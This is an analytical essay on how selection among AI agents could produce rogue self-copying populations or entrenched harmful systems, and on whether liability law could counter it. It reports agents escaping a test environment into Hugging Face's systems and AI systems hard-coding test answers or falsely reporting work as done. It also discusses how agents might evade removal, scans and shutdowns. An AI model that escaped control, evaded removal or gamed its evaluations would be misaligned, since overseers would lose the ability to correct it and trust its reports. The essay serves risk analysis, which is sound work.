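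If 100 such lineages start independently, the chance that all of them die out is (1/1.1)^100, or about 1 in 14,000. *Modelling the Transmission Dynamics of Tuberculosis in the Ashanti Region of Ghana* multiplies the chances in the same way for an outbreak that starts from several patients. The first few failures would be weak evidence that agents of some type cannot spread. Even if they can, there is a 39 percent chance that the first ten to escape will all leave lineages that die out.

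These figures depend on how much the number of copies varies by chance from agent to agent. If that number follows a Poisson distribution, which is less spread out than a geometric one, a lineage with R = 1.1 dies out about 82 percent of the time instead of 91 percent. The assumption that lineages die out independently matters more. If all 100 lineages use the same company's model, the company can end every one of them by withdrawing access.

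### Adapting before dying out

Removal can shrink a population of agents and still fail in the end. Suppose 1,000 agents escape and each leaves 0.9 copies on average (R = 0.9). Those copies leave another 0.81 per founder, and the series adds up to 9 copies per founder, or 9,000 in all. The population falls by a tenth each generation and averages less than one agent after 66 generations. Anyone tracking this decline might reasonably conclude that the problem was going away.

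Now suppose that one copy in 1,000 has a change that raises R to 1.1. About nine of the 9,000 copies will have it, and each of the nine has a 1 in 11 chance of founding a lineage that lasts. The chance that at least one does is

1 − e^(−9/11) ≈ 56%

*Influenza emergence in the face of evolutionary constraints* asks the same question about flu, namely whether a strain with R below 1 can mutate before it goes extinct. The answer for AI agents changes a great deal with the inputs:

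| Case | Chance that a lineage escapes |
|---|---|
| Starting R of 0.9, one change raises it to 1.1 | 56% |
| Better removal lowers the starting R to 0.5 | 9% |
| The change raises R to 2 | 99% |
| Escape takes two changes, and one alone has no effect | 0.7% |
| The two-change case, with 100 separate releases | 52% |

The number of changes needed matters most. Breban (2024), in *Emergence failure of early epidemics*, distinguishes between a germ one mutation away from causing an epidemic and one that must first go through a long chain of mutations that don't affect its spread. Repeated releases can succeed even when each one is unlikely to. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* simulates a poorly adapted germ that keeps arriving from animals until one outbreak produces an adapted strain.

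All the inputs in the table are invented. The calculation also assumes that each agent spreads or fails independently of the others, that R stays constant for each type, that agents never run out of machines to spread to, and that nobody learns from the first escape. AI agents could make escape more or less likely than calculated. Exact copies would never produce the change, while agents that rewrite their own instructions might look for it deliberately and find it far more often than once in 1,000 copies. Defenders who study an early escape can lower R for every lineage at once.

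### Does imperfect control breed resistance?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect imperfect control to select for AI systems that can escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Suppose that easy-to-remove agents have an R of 0.9 and hard-to-remove agents have an R of 1.1. Over 20 generations, the ratio of hard-to-remove to easy-to-remove agents would grow about 55-fold. If nobody removed any agents, being hard to remove would give no advantage.

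Removing the agents that are easy to remove also helps the rest by eliminating their competitors. In experiments, adding susceptible bacteria to a mostly resistant population slowed its growth in the presence of an antibiotic, apparently because the two kinds competed. This worked only when the experimenters could tolerate a fairly large number of bacteria. Defenders could in principle leave harmless rogue agents running to crowd out worse ones, but few people would want thousands of them on the internet.

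Imperfect control can still help. In the table, lowering the starting R from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the chance of escape from 56 to 9 percent, because fewer copies mean fewer chances for a useful change to appear. The argument supports removing agents quickly while there are few of them, and using several unrelated measures so that no single change defeats them all. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for the same reason. Müller and his co-authors want absolute human control over AI reproduction, which is more than the comparison with antibiotics justifies.

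Boudry accepts that rogue agents would evolve resistance, and points out that smallpox is the only infectious human disease that people have eradicated. But he expects neither side to win the resulting arms race for good, because parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct and predators rarely kill all their prey. He thinks the exception would be an AI that had a slight advantage and improved itself too fast for anyone to respond, which he finds very implausible.

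Boudry is right that persistence and dominance are different. Most of the germs that people have failed to eradicate do not threaten civilisation. His rule about parasites is less reliable, given what the chytrid fungus did to frogs. He mentions another exception himself, which is that human hunters wiped out many large animals at the end of the last ice age. He replies that those animals faced a far more intelligent enemy, whereas rogue AI would have to compete with "docile, well-aligned AIs".

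AI systems under human control currently outnumber rogue ones. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem in September 2026. A rogue population would have to be very large to match what the big companies could use against it. However, defenders who find a rogue agent cannot always remove it. Security companies understood the Conficker worm well, but they could not make the owners of infected computers clean them.

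Vermeer (2025) finds "hunter/killer AI" speculative in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND. AI hunters might get out of control themselves, and nobody knows whether they would work against a sophisticated opponent.

One of Boudry's readers gives another reason for calm by comparing rogue agents to feral dogs, which still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them because their ancestors were pets. Rogue agents would likewise start with whatever good behaviour their developers had trained into them. That training should help as long as the agents keep the same weights, since editing a prompt does not undo it. It would help less if an agent switched to a public model that someone had altered to remove its safeguards.

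Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in their reply to Boudry, rely on the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. The principle is a reason to act early even if Boudry's forecast is more likely, but it isn't evidence that rogue agents would win.

### Paying for a large population

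In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described an early version of this danger, in which agents could earn their own income, buy computing power with it and grow into a large population outside human control. Since then, the evidence for some parts of that scenario has grown much stronger than the evidence for others.

It is now easier to believe that agents could copy themselves. Agents have installed model weights on machines they broke into, and the Toronto worm has spread through a test network. According to Lo and Zhao, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test took part in the attack on Hugging Face. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lieu, a member of the US Congress, adds that the models were on the internet unchecked for four days and used exposed logins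 to enter at least four publicly available services. Four days would be enough for many rounds of copying, though these agents are not known to have copied themselves.

There is much less evidence about income. Renting the two GPUs that Qwen3.5-122B needs costs about $44,000 to $70,000 a year. If every copy needed its own pair, 10,000 copies would need $440 million to $700 million a year. Several agents can share one installation of a model, which lowers the cost per agent, but the most capable models need far more hardware. A model with 5 terabytes of weights, a plausible size for a very large one, would fill the memory of about eight servers with eight high-end GPUs each.

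Agents that carry only text files have lower costs, and some hosting companies offer free servers that would be enough for them. They still need access to a model. If they pay for it by card, a bank can stop the payments, but cryptocurrency payments are harder to block. People may also help them for money, out of conviction or out of curiosity. At least one developer has promoted a project for agents that fund and copy themselves.

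Stealing computing avoids the bill, but vulnerable machines can run out. Suppose that R measures how well an agent spreads when every vulnerable machine is free, and that spread slows in proportion as machines fill up. If people keep cleaning machines but leave them vulnerable, growth stops when the agents occupy a share of

1 − 1/R

of those machines. Agents with R = 1.1 level off at 9 percent, while agents with R = 3 reach 67 percent. A lineage that has only just escaped removal would therefore be a lasting nuisance that most vulnerable machines never have at any one time. It would have to keep improving, or find new kinds of machines, to become much larger.

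Criminal income could run out in a similar way. If thousands of agents try the same scam, banks and victims learn to recognise it, and each agent earns less. Agents that did useful work would meet less resistance, but they would compete with legal services from companies that have better hardware and do not need to hide.

A rogue agent inside an AI company would not have to pay to run, because the company already owns the weights and the GPUs. It could use a great deal of computing without earning anything, but once the company noticed, it could switch off the machines. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of the risk from rogue agents inside AI companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part.

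A variant of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, imagined self-copying AI systems spreading without human oversight from mid-2026. No self-sustaining population of such systems is known as of December, so the forecast was at best too early. In the story, the rogue systems cause repeated crises, which keep governments willing to cooperate, and the world eventually stabilises. Visible damage tends to provoke a response, so a population that caused little obvious harm might have longer to grow.

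### When removal can no longer keep up

R can rise as a population grows if people have a limited capacity to remove agents. Suppose each agent makes a copy every ten days on average, and defenders can find and remove 10,000 agents a day. At 100,000 agents, new copies match removals. A population of 90,000 makes 9,000 copies a day and shrinks, while a population of 110,000 makes 11,000 and grows, so the defenders fall further behind every day.

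A fixed limit of this kind is realistic when each removal needs an investigator, a court order or the cooperation of a machine's owner, but not when one action stops every agent, such as a software patch or a model provider cutting off access. The danger of passing a turning point is therefore greatest for agents that run their own weights on neglected machines in many countries.

Governments might also lose time working out what they were facing. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president on a response. A key need was to identify who was behind the attack, since the right international response depends on it.

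The remaining options are drastic. Vermeer looked at measures the United States could take quickly and alone, with worldwide effect. One is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, which creates an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings might still protect many computers, the pulses could badly damage the power grid, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. Another is to shut down the internet, which would severely disrupt essential services and probably would not work completely, because the network has many alternative routes.

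Vermeer concludes that none of the tools he studied is likely to be reliable. But he assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers and has goals that threaten people on a large scale, which goes well beyond anything unplanned spread has produced. He also leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which would be the obvious first step against a smaller outbreak. Axios's *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are building emergency shutdown systems, but that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop an AI designed to evade shutdown. Selection for surviving shutdown could produce some of the same abilities without anyone designing them.

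The chance of lasting dominance also depends on whether AI systems can do without people. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI that relies entirely on people to restore it after failures cannot drive the human population to zero. As the human population shrinks, people repair less of the AI, so the next failures destroy more of it and the population recovers. This protection ends once AI can restore itself well enough to keep growing without human help.

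Chance can then decide the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions and a partly self-sufficient AI, the human population reached a path of lasting growth within ten human generations in 52 percent of runs. In two runs that Lo and Zhao compare in detail, the population that did well experienced five large AI failures in its first generation, while the one that declined experienced only one. The failures slowed the growth of AI and gave helpful behaviour time to become common enough to sustain people. The 52 percent figure depends on settings that Lo and Zhao chose for illustration, and real AI systems are still far from maintaining their own power stations and chip factories.

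### Systems that people could switch off but keep

AI agents would not need to escape or make hidden copies of themselves to become dominant through the market. A company knows where its agents are, pays for them every month and can cancel the contract, but the cost of doing without them could stop it from doing so.

Suppose a faulty agent costs a business $1 million a year, and the business plans three years ahead. Early on, while staff still know the work, replacing the agent would cost $200,000, so the business would replace it. After five years of use, the experienced staff have left and suppliers' systems are built to work with the agent. Replacement would then cost $5 million, more than the $3 million in losses it would prevent over three years, so the business would keep the agent and accept the harm, even though the agent had done nothing to protect itself.

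The reproduction number, R, applies here too. Suppose each agent in use leads other businesses to adopt 0.15 similar agents a year. If businesses drop an agent after five years on average, R is 0.75 and the type gradually disappears. If the agent is so hard to replace that they keep it for ten years on average, R is 1.5 and the type spreads. It spreads without doing better work or avoiding detection, so even perfect detection of AI agents would make no difference.

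Businesses can switch to another supplier, a defence that victims of a worm lack. Replacing one company's agent with another's may be cheap even when going back to human workers is not. Businesses could then drop a faulty type of agent while becoming more dependent on AI in general. People would lose the ability to correct the systems they rely on only if the alternatives shared the same faults, or if all the agents were so closely connected that nobody could change one without changing the rest. Critch's production web is a hypothetical example of the second case.

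Dependence could also weaken people's influence over decisions even if no single agent becomes irreplaceable. Lo and Zhao cite work by Kulveit and colleagues on how this might happen gradually as reliance on AI grows.

This route has no clear point of no return. Businesses can retrain people, and governments can phase out a dangerous type of agent over several years, but both get harder as fewer people remember how to do the work. In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy as agents become part of economic, technical and social systems. For a business, resilience might mean keeping trained staff and regularly practising a day's work without its agents. This keeps it feasible to remove the agents, but the business pays for it every year, while competitors that skip the practice save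 the money until something goes wrong.

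## Does selection remove the need for planning and strategic awareness?

A business can lose the ability to replace a faulty AI agent even though the agent has planned nothing. Carlsmith's argument covers only systems that plan and that understand what power over people would let them do. Selection therefore looks like a way to reach his conclusion with fewer assumptions, but people who say so may be making any of three claims:

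- No planning: no system plans anything, and harmful variants spread because they leave more copies or stay in use longer.
- Ordinary planning: systems plan the tasks that people give them, but not to gain power. Selection spreads the ones whose working habits happen to gather it.
- Planning for power: systems do plan to gain power, and they exist because selection favoured planners of that kind.

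The claim that selection can lead to harmful dominance without planning requires neither of Carlsmith's conditions, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Agents whose plans take no account of what power would achieve meet only the first condition. Agents that plan for power meet both, and selection explains only how they came to meet them.

Hendrycks makes all three claims at different points. The liver fluke in his example doesn't plan, his advertising agents plan campaigns, and some of his later agents value power. Evidence for one claim may give little support to the others. For example, the simulated market in which unaware agents became less accurate supports the no-planning claim but gives no reason to expect agents that scheme.

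Carlsmith understands planning broadly and requires no particular algorithm, only behaviour close enough to planning that people can predict it by assuming the agent plans. He does not count a forest fire as a planner, although it spreads reliably and is hard to stop, and a population of agents that merely evolved would be much like the fire.

Several programs that do not plan can form a system that plans. In Carlsmith's example, four programs together do a chief executive's planning: one proposes business strategies, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third judges whether people would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen strategy into tasks. So for dominance to arise without planning, there must be no planning by the individual agents or by the group. Critch's production web does not meet this condition.

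### How selection could produce planners that want power

The best-known account of this process is *What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019). He describes influence-seeking patterns, anything that tries to expand its own influence, such as an organism, a corrupt bureaucrat or a company obsessed with growth. These patterns tend to grow, so they can come to dominate a large system unless competition or deliberate effort holds them back.

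Machine learning tries a huge number of policies, or ways of responding to situations, and keeps those that score well in training. Suppose one policy aims only to do its task well, while another aims for influence and has worked out that developers give more influence to systems that score well. Both get high scores, so selecting by score does not favor the first.

Christiano does not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. He worries that many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. But training changes policies gradually, so a policy may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. If it still misunderstands its goal slightly, though, a little more influence-seeking might raise the score as much as a better understanding would. He finds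 it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

Influence-seekers would be hard to remove once they existed. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. *What failure looks like* compares efforts to suppress influence-seeking to an immune system. These efforts would work only while the defenders knew more than the influence-seekers. People might have to automate the defences to keep up, and the automated defenders would then be under the same pressure to seek influence.

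For a long time, the systems would mostly be useful. Christiano expects this to end once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. The change would probably come during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack. It could also happen without bloodshed, with military leaders giving an order one day and finding that nobody carries it out.

A comment beneath the post describes this as selection for systems that try to increase their power and numbers. But these systems understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach their goals, so the power-seeking argument still applies to them. Carlsmith cites this scenario as an example of a catastrophe that many uncoordinated power-seekers could cause together without any single system causing it alone.

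The first half of Christiano's post describes a scenario closer to ordinary planning. In it, AI systems get better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer complaints about crime, and eventually achieve this by suppressing complaints. People gradually lose their ability to steer society, though the systems pursue only the targets they were given.

*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a more recent work from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that current systems often take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected answers to tests directly into a program or playing down problems with their work. It argues that such behaviour increasingly resembles "fitness-seeking", a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. *Fitness-Seekers*, also from Redwood Research, distinguishes these motives from fixed habits. A system that has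 merely learned to write in the answers to faulty tests is not fitness-seeking, whereas a "deployment influence seeker" wants to be selected as an end in itself and would give up reward to achieve it.

An AI system can cheat on a test out of habit or because it wants to be selected. These two kinds of system would behave differently in an unfamiliar situation where the habit no longer helped, because the one that wanted to be selected could look for another way. Cheating is therefore good evidence that training rewards something developers did not intend, but weaker evidence that the system is planning for power.

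Selection can also produce planners that want something else. Carlsmith describes simulated creatures, evolved by Ackley and Littman, that could hide from predators in trees. They became so attached to the trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave. Humans evolved to pass on their genes, but many use birth control. In both cases, selection favoured goals that had been correlated with reproduction, and individuals kept pursuing those goals when the correlation no longer held. AI planners would want power only if wanting it, or something close to it, had helped their predecessors to spread.

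Selection weakens one objection to the power-seeking argument. Some critics say that people seek power because evolution rewarded their ancestors for it, and that AI systems have no such history. Carlsmith replies that power is useful for most goals, whatever a system's history. But AI agents that competed for resources over a long period would have such a history too. Carlsmith discusses this kind of competition in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, where he says the hardest problem is "locust-like" value systems that care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible.

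### The six premises

Carlsmith notes that people could argue directly about AI systems that cause catastrophes, without mentioning agency or goals. They would then have to explain why anyone should expect such catastrophes, and he thinks the usefulness of power to planners is the strongest explanation. Selection offers another, which changes some of his premises and leaves others as they were:

| Carlsmith's premise | No planning | Ordinary planning | Planning for power |
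|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable, strategically aware planners become feasible | Drops planning and awareness | Drops awareness | Still needed |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | Replaced | Replaced | Still needed |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | Replaced | Replaced | Still needed |
| 4. Some seek power and do vast damage | Drops the seeking, needs the damage | Drops the seeking, needs the damage | Still needed |
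| 5. This permanently disempowers humanity | Still needed | Still needed | Still needed |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | Still needed | Still needed | Still needed |

Without the planning and strategic awareness that premise 1 requires, agents would still need to be capable. A worm as simple as Slammer can spread, but agents would have to be good at essential work to take it over. Carlsmith allows many smaller systems to supply this capability together, and a population of specialised agents could too.

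In premise 2, an incentive to keep or copy systems replaces the incentive to build them. On the market route, the two incentives are nearly the same, because companies build more of what sells. On the self-copying route, people's incentives matter much less after the first release. Carlsmith says he would be substantially comforted to learn that strategic planners were not especially useful. Selection makes this less reassuring, because simple specialised tools can also spread and become hard to replace.

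The selection argument replaces Carlsmith's premise 3, which concerns how hard it is to build a safe system, with the claim that a population of agents is hard to keep safe. Even if every leading company knew how to build harmless agents, harmful ones could still take over if they left more successors and passed on the traits that gave them this advantage. Nobody has shown that dangerous traits have such an advantage in real markets, so this premise is not obviously easier to establish than Carlsmith's.

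Whether any system seeks power no longer matters for premise 4, but the harm must still be enormous. Carlsmith's threshold is more than $1 trillion, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. An agent that wastes a company's money, or a worm that shuts down cash machines for a day, does far less harm than that.

The failure of correction in premise 5 is the hardest part of the argument to explain without planning. A strategic system can behave well until it is strong enough to resist correction, and Carlsmith expects fewer warnings as systems get better at predicting what people will notice. A system without a plan cannot time its misbehavior this way, so small failures would probably come before large ones, and people could respond by recalling products, passing laws or agreeing on international limits.

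Warnings do not always lead to correction, however. Carlsmith's own example is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem kept getting worse. Carbon dioxide cannot plan or evade detection, but people failed to deal with it because emitters got the benefits while most of the harm fell on others. Businesses that depended on a dangerous type of AI agent would have similar incentives. This is probably the best reason to think that an unplanned process could outlast attempts at correction. Climate change has not disempowered humanity, though, and governments can still act on it.

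Premise 5 also requires the loss of power to be permanent. If agents that don't plan wrecked the economy and died out with it, the surviving people could take charge again. Lasting disempowerment would require AI systems that kept themselves running, or people who kept maintaining them but couldn't change them.

Carlsmith gives premise 6 a probability of 95 percent. One reason for his doubt is that AI systems that took power might build a good future of their own. A population of AI systems that did not plan would not be trying to build any future, so this reason would be weaker.

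Removing conditions from an argument does not necessarily make its conclusion more probable. Carlsmith's 2021 estimates for his six premises were 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 5.1 percent. Treating the first two premises as certain would raise the product to 9.9 percent. But his estimates for the later premises assume strategic planners, which are harder to correct. If premise 5 had only a 10 percent chance of being true for systems that did not plan, the product would fall to 2.5 percent, even with the first two premises certain.

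### Can trial and error replace foresight?

Carlsmith thinks planning is especially useful in complex, unfamiliar environments that allow little trial and error. Selection works by trial and error, so it can best replace planning where agents meet the same obstacle repeatedly and some survive each time.

In a hide-and-seek experiment at OpenAI, two teams of AI players learned through repetition to control objects, though they earned no direct reward for doing so. They played in a simulated space that contained blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to block the entrance to their room, the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith thinks it is unclear how much the players were planning. The experiment used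 training rather than selection between agents, but both processes keep whatever has worked before.

Suppose a security scan removes 90 percent of ordinary rogue agents but always misses those that store their files in an unusual place. If 1 agent in 100 does this at the start, the share rises to 9 percent after one scan, 50 percent after two and 91 percent after three, even if no agent knows that the scans exist.

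A single decisive response is different. Suppose people leave the agents alone for 100 generations and then shut down every machine in use at once, so only agents with a backup in storage survive. Suppose also that keeping a backup reduces the number of copies an agent makes by 5 percent per generation. If 1 agent in 100 keeps a backup at the start, only about 1 in 17,000 will still do so when the shutdown comes. A population of 10,000 would more likely than not have no agents with backups left, while a population of a million would have about 60.

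Selection would have removed the backups because they used resources without any benefit until the shutdown. A planner could have read about the government's intentions and made a backup the night before. Even so, 60 survivors might be enough to rebuild the population, which is a reason to act decisively while a population is small.

Agents could also be prepared by accident. An agent that kept copies with several hosting companies to get through ordinary outages would survive a deliberate shutdown at any one of them. Selection for handling small, frequent problems can therefore help against a rare, large one if the two are similar enough.

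On the market route, most obstacles come up often. Thousands of businesses decide every year whether to renew a contract, so selection has many failures to act on. A national ban on a whole type of agent would be much less familiar, but people could supply the foresight. Companies that relied on the agents would see the ban coming and lobby against it, as they do with other rules that would cost them money. The agents would then be protected by the companies' planning without doing any themselves.

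### Agents that can plan ordinary tasks

Language-model agents already plan their work, so the no-planning claim applies to few of the systems that worry people most. It is more realistic to assume ordinary planning, which lets agents handle some situations that selection has not prepared them for. For example, an agent that has to keep a website online can deal with a kind of failure that none of its predecessors met. If someone tries to switch the agent off, it may treat this as another interruption to work around, even though it has no interest in power for its own sake.

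Planning would also speed up selection, because an agent that works out a useful trick can pass it on in its notes to agents that could not have found it themselves.

Carlsmith accepts that a system can plan badly or harmfully without seeking power. His example is an AI that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it should supply. This could do great harm, but the system neither hacks into other computers to improve its calculations nor stops people from taking the grid back. He can also imagine a version that understands power well but never considers plans that involve it.

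He doubts such restraint would be easy to maintain. The system would have to know that extra power would help it and consistently ignore this, which seems to him "a delicate dance". Training might still produce this restraint, because developers penalise the power-seeking they can see, and he says that success would be great news for safety. But competition after training could undo the restraint if agents that sometimes gave themselves extra access finished more work and nobody objected.

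The boundary may already be hard to find. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking that developers did not intend include hacking and breaking out of a contained environment. The OpenAI agents that left their test and entered Hugging Face's systems did both, apparently to solve the test. Their ultimate aim may have been only a good score, but an agent can seek power as a means to a narrow aim.

Very capable agents that do ordinary planning will therefore probably come to meet Carlsmith's conditions. They fall outside those conditions only while they do not understand what power would do for them, or leave that knowledge out of their plans. As they learn more about the world and take on longer tasks, the selection argument and the power-seeking argument increasingly apply to the same systems.

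### Does AI have goals, and can it deceive?

Boudry thinks much of this debate goes wrong by treating AI systems as if they had interests. In biology, he argues, deception means passing on false information to benefit one's own survival or reproduction, so it requires something that stands to gain. Genes can gain in this sense, even though they have no minds, because their future numbers depend on their effects. He says a language model in use has nothing to gain, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

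Boudry also distinguishes two meanings of "goal". Living things have drives that persist across situations and are tied to a sense of self and an impulse to survive. An AI system's goal is a narrow target that applies in a particular context. A language model, for example, does nothing until someone prompts it. In his view, people who fear AI domination switch from the narrow meaning to the broad one without justification.

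Boudry argues that language models can appear deceptive without having evolved to deceive, because they learn from text by humans, who often deceive each other. A model in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI might say. Boudry thinks evidence of evolved deception would instead show deceptive agents outcompeting honest ones over many generations, with deceptiveness being heritable and useful in the environment where selection took place.

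Deception can succeed without intent. *After 150 years of watching* describes experiments in which Floreano and colleagues evolved communication in simple robots and found that deceptive strategies could emerge. The review concludes that comparisons between species or machines should look at how complex and flexible their deception is, because even very simple systems can deceive in the functional sense.

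AI systems can also learn to deceive by trial and error, without modelling anyone's mind. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites AlphaGo's ruses and Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy and learned to hold back information. Neither uses an explicit model of its opponent. Such systems are sometimes easy to trick, which suggests that deception learned only from experience may fail when people respond in a new way.

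Müller and colleagues add that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training, especially if the systems can also act. That leverage could help the systems gain further abilities, including copying themselves with heritable changes. If an agent falsely reports work as finished and a customer pays for it, the customer loses the same amount of money whether or not the agent meant to lie.

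Both positions have merit, but they affect the three claims differently. Under the no-planning claim, Boudry's own definition allows AI to have interests. If customers renew the agents that mislead them and companies copy those agents' prompts, the prompts have an interest in deception in the same sense that genes have interests. That interest may belong to the line of copies rather than to the single agent a customer is using. Boudry's objection then becomes a factual claim that no such selection is happening today, which is easier to defend for deception that developers notice.

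Deception that works without intent also has limits. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* cites a well-known result from signalling theory that dishonesty can exist only where it can exploit honesty. If most agents lied about their work, buyers would stop believing agents' reports and the advantage of lying would shrink. A population could still contain enough deceptive agents to cause serious harm, but selection would not necessarily make every agent deceptive.

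Ordinary planning needs goals only in Boudry's narrow sense. An agent with the goal of closing customer complaints might learn that false assurances close them quickly. Although the agent has no sense of self and will forget the customer within minutes, false assurances will spread if companies copy the agent with the best figures. Boudry can therefore be right about what AI wants without people being any safer.

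His objection is strongest against the claim that AI systems will plan for power, since a moth's deceptive wings are no evidence that an AI system will plan to control people. Showing that would require evidence of objectives that guide an agent's behaviour across many situations. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, answers that people in AI companies talk about models' motives because doing so helps them predict behaviour. Boudry replies that this assumes the point in dispute, that each system has goals coherent enough to make it a unified agent.

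The power-seeking argument does not require the drives Boudry describes. Carlsmith does not assume that a planner's objectives are long-term or constant across circumstances, and a system may plan only after someone gives it a task. A narrow goal could therefore lead a system to seek power during one long assignment. Short assignments would leave less time to gain and use power, so Boudry's point still counts against predictions that today's agents will scheme for years. One of his readers expects this to change soon, because the tasks that agents can complete keep getting longer.

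### Adding a second route to the risk

If harmful dominance can arise without planning for power, the total risk is higher than the risk from power-seeking alone. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe through planning is 5 percent and that selection adds an independent 2 percent chance of catastrophe without planning. The chance of avoiding both is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, so the chance of at least one is 6.9 percent. The 5 percent is similar to Carlsmith's 2021 estimate, but there is no evidence for the 2 percent.

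The two routes are probably not independent, because careless companies, weak regulation and poor tools for inspecting AI systems would make both more likely. If half of the selection catastrophes happened in worlds where planning would have led to catastrophe anyway, the total would be 6 percent. If all of them did, the total would be the same 5 percent as from planning alone.

A serious but recoverable outbreak of unplanned agents could also lower the risk from strategic systems, because it might frighten governments into strict controls that would make it harder for those systems to gain power. The chance of catastrophe through planning would then fall below 5 percent, so nobody could simply combine the two original figures.

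Only the no-planning claim and ordinary planning belong in the additional 2 percent. Christiano's influence-seekers are already counted in the risk from planning, so including them here would count them twice. Someone persuaded by his account should instead raise the estimate for premise 3, because selection is another reason safe systems may be hard to build. Raising it from 40 to 50 percent, with Carlsmith's other 2021 figures unchanged, raises the overall estimate from 5.1 to 6.4 percent.

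Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound. He would add perhaps "a percentage point or two" for power-seeking that does not fit all six premises, including power-seeking by systems that lack the planning or awareness he requires. This addition does not cover catastrophes in which power-seeking is not central. Dominance by agents that merely spread, or that businesses cannot afford to replace, would need a separate estimate.

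## Can liability and licensing change which AI systems succeed?

Businesses keep and copy the AI agents that earn them the most. A rule that makes harm expensive for whoever deploys an agent therefore gives businesses a reason not to keep or copy harmful ones. This works even if the agents plan nothing, because the rule changes the incentives of the businesses that choose them.

Suppose system A earns its owner 100 a year and causes 30 of harm to other people, while system B earns 90 and harms nobody. A's net value to society is 70, but owners who pay for none of the harm will prefer A. If they pay a share s of the harm, A brings them 100 − 30s, which is less than 90 only if s is greater than one-third.

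The further liability exceeds that threshold, the faster A's market share falls. Suppose each system multiplies in proportion to what its owner keeps. Without liability, A grows from 1 to 50 percent of the market in about 44 generations. Starting from 50 percent, A shrinks to 1 percent in about 80 generations if owners pay for half the harm, and in about 18 if they pay for all of it.

Weaker liability can still help if A is easy to repair. If spending 5 would cut A's harm from 30 to 3, the repair saves its owner money as long as the owner must pay for more than about 19 percent of the harm.

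### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law lets injured people sue whoever harmed them. In the United States, most claims about AI would require proof of negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. The victim must point to a precaution that would have prevented the injury. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil, not building or deploying the system doesn't count as such a precaution. An owner of system A who takes every customary precaution would therefore owe no damages, and A would spread.

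Under strict liability, an owner must pay for harm even if they were not careless. American courts already apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. He thinks advanced AI belongs in the same category.

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that strict liability also gives companies a reason to look for new safety methods, whereas negligence law requires only established ones. He was replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who give tort law a smaller role and worry that strict liability might hinder innovation. Weil answers that strict liability would discourage a project only if its risks outweighed its expected benefits, and that governments can subsidise research that benefits everyone. The first point assumes that courts can price the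 harm fairly well. If they overestimated it, strict liability would drive out useful systems too.

### Disasters too large to pay for

A company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. Suppose a system has a 0.2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected harm of $2 billion. A company worth $50 billion would lose everything in the disaster, but its expected loss is $100 million, or 5 percent of the expected harm. That is well below the one-third that system B needed. A smaller company would bear an even smaller share, so ordinary liability could give an advantage to companies with little to lose.

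Weil proposes charging for the risk of disaster when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into joining. The drug injures 100 of them, and ordinary damages are $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent risk of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, so it adds $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each victim.

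American law would have to change before a court could award punitive damages this way. Courts normally require malice or recklessness, are reluctant to award a high multiple of the ordinary damages (here it is 200), and have no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislation is the likelier route. He accepts that juries would struggle to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but argues that regulators have to make the same estimate earlier, with less information.

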